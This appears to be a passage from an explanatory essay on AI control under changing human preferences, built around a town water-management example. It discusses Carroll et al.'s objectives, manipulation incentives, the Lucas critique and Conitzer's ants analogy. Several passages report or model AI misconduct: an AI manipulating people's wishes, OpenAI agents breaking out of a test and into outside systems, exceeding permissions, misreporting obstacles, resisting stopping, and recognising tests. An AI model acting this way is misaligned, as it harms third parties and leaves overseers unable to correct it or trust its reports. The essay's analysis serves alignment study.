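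They also show that an AI may gain by manipulating people even if it thinks the manipulation is probably wrong. For example, helping the residents get what they currently want might be worth 10, but the AI could instead persuade them to want something very easy to supply. It thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that this would override their real wishes and produce an outcome worth 9.5, and a 1 per cent chance that the new wish would be genuine and worth 100. Persuading them is worth about 10.4 on average, so the AI does it.

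The usual model also assumes that the goal stays the same. After ten complaints about herons, the AI puts the odds that the residents care at about a million to one. If the residents then lose interest and stop complaining, the odds will take ten more years of failed nests to return to even. An AI that allowed for changing goals would give old evidence less weight and recognize the change sooner.

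*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The AI is uncertain which utility function (a single scale that ranks every outcome) a person has, but it assumes there is one. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If a resident can't say how many tonnes of wheat a heron is worth, there may be no answer to find through more observation. The AI may still be able to help by looking for plans that are good for both the herons and the wheat.

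### Eight ways to serve someone who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed goal. Standard models of AI decisions have a state of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both the world and the person:

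(s, θ) → (next s, next θ)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. If no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, somebody has to decide which of those functions count.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 as he is now, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, three rounds are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it converts him. The paper compares eight objectives that the AI could have instead:

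| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can stop people changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
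| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they change | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

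An AI that follows a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it once he was one. An AI that follows his initial wishes talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him from quitting, even though he is unhappy.

The final-reward objective resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. An answer that wins approval through flattery then scores as well as one that wins it on merit.

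ParetoUD is the paper's most cautious proposal. The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among those plans, it picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Teaching the residents how aquifers work would probably pass, but persuading them to give up the canals would fail if they object now, even if they might be pleased afterwards. The test is harder to pass over longer periods, because people could change in more ways. If each of 20 possible versions had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving a plan, all 20 would approve it only 12 per cent of the time.

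Longer planning creates a problem for real-time reward too. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always change them. A change that loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 1 point a day produces a net gain in under three years. An AI that plans fifty years ahead to protect the aquifer therefore also looks far enough ahead to gain from changing the residents. Looking only one step ahead isn't safe either, because it favors things like clickbait, which pleases people at first but loses their trust later.

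These examples are tiny, and they show only that each objective fails in at least one case. But they assume that the AI knows every reward function and how its actions affect them, so better inference wouldn't remove the problem. The comparison with doing nothing is harder to apply to a real town. After an AI has run the pumps for thirty years, switching them off is drastic, and nobody knows what the residents would have wanted if the AI had never existed.

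Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. They also suggest applying the model to a whole society. Over a century, the AI would come to serve people who weren't born when it started. If it still optimized the initial reward, it would put the wishes of people who had died ahead of those of the people it was serving.

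### When people adjust to the controller

People can also upset an AI's plans without changing their goals. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a model fitted to past behaviour may fail once a government acts on it, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

For example, the town's records might show that households use 10 per cent less water whenever the reservoir falls to half full. The AI counts on this saving in its drought plan and also promises to open reserve wells before anyone has to ration water. In the next drought, households save only 1 per cent when the reservoir falls to half full. They used to save because a low reservoir meant a 50 per cent chance of rationing, and the AI's promise cut that chance to 5 per cent.

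A model that linked saving to expectations would have predicted this. If households save 20 per cent multiplied by the chance of rationing they expect, they save 10 per cent before the promise and 1 per cent after it. For this reason, Lucas wanted economists to base their models on people's aims and expectations. The AI can't infer those from the records without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and the policy may also change the aims.

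Feedback helps, because the AI would see within weeks that households weren't saving and could correct its model. It would have more trouble if people reacted anew to every correction. Keeping to a few stable, public rules would give people less to react to, but would also limit how quickly the AI could respond to a surprise.

### What ants would ask for

Obeying people's wishes can also leave their interests unprotected. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants in the way people want AI to serve them. The humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because they have studied only the tasks ants care about. The colonies collapse even though the humans keep doing those tasks well.

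Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom, and something goes wrong each time. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters set up anteater farms. Humans who may only give advice can't explain infection to an ant. If humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop a medicine. In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

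Unlike ants, people can say what outcome they want and understand evidence that they got it. Townspeople in 1800 couldn't have asked for chlorine in their water, but they could have asked for water that didn't make anyone ill, and a doctor from the future could have explained the treatment and shown them that it worked. An AI can therefore use methods people don't understand to protect an interest they do understand, and report the results in terms they can check, such as how many people fell ill.

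That reply is weaker for choices about ends that people can't understand. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from modern physics, since an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. But he applies the comparison only to an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He thinks that with a less advanced AI, people could still usefully weigh in on decisions, though they would need a lot of effort and help.

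### Are free choices disturbances?

A controller treats the residents' decisions as disturbances, like the weather, and normally tries to cancel their effects. But the residents wanted a say in how the town shares its water, so some of their decisions are part of what the AI is supposed to protect.

Suppose the AI's plan for the canals is worth 10 to the residents and their own plan is worth 8, but they value making the decision themselves at 3. They are then better off deciding, because 8 plus 3 is more than 10. An AI whose goals leave out the value they place on deciding would take the decision away from them, just as it might sacrifice any other outcome its goals leave out.

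Adding "residents feel that they have a say" to the AI's goals wouldn't solve this, because residents could feel that way even if their votes changed nothing. The AI may be able to predict the vote perfectly without taking away their say. They lose it if the AI would have carried out its own plan however they voted, or would have kept trying to change their minds until they agreed.

Some choices need to be cancelled because they would take away other people's choices. A farmer who drills a deep well beside the sea, for example, can spoil everyone else's water. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is one attempt to weigh such losses of choice against each other.

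Comprehensive control could leave room for free choices, as a safe set does. If five of six canal plans keep the aquifer fresh, the AI can rule out the sixth and let the council choose among the rest. The AI would still have a great deal of power over the list, and if it found reasons to rule out four plans, the council would have little left to decide.

### Whether current agents stay within their authority

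An AI can't follow people's changing wishes if it goes past the limits they set or misreports what it has done. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its new model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

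Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to stop before a task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

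The decision shows that a newer, more persistent model can be worse at respecting limits. The company's tests caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of testing, but outsiders learned of other failures only after they had happened. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

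OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

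Both findings matter for long-term control because a council can't make corrections if it doesn't hear about obstacles, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero also can't rule out rare failures. These tests check whether an agent obeys a limit during one task. They don't cover changing wishes, where the town's AI would have to notice that residents wanted to move the limit.

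### What long trials of delegation could settle

Researchers could study this directly by randomly assigning towns to three arrangements for ten years. In some towns, an AI would run the water system and consult the council only on major decisions. In others, it would propose plans and the council would choose. The rest would carry on without an AI. Independent interviewers would ask residents every year what they wanted.

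The towns without an AI would show how residents' wishes change without its influence, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues need. If 60 per cent of residents in the AI-run towns came to favour closing the canals, against 40 per cent elsewhere, the AI would probably have caused the difference. Researchers could then give everyone the same facts about the aquifer. If support in the other towns also rose to 60 per cent, the AI had probably changed people's minds by informing them. If it stayed at 40, the AI might have manipulated residents of its towns, or they might have got used to living without canals.

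The trial could also measure how quickly an AI follows a council's real change of mind. Some councils would agree to reverse a priority in a randomly chosen year. Researchers would time how long the AI took to act on the reversal and check whether it argued, delayed or misreported. Auditors would compare everything the AI did with what the council had authorised. The AI's forecasts would face the Lucas critique, since residents would have years to learn its habits and could change their behaviour in response.

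A ten-year trial would be too short to show what happens to people who have never lived without the AI. If the AI influenced residents to change their wishes and they were glad of the change, the trial could show how this happened, but not whether the AI should have followed their old wishes or their new ones.
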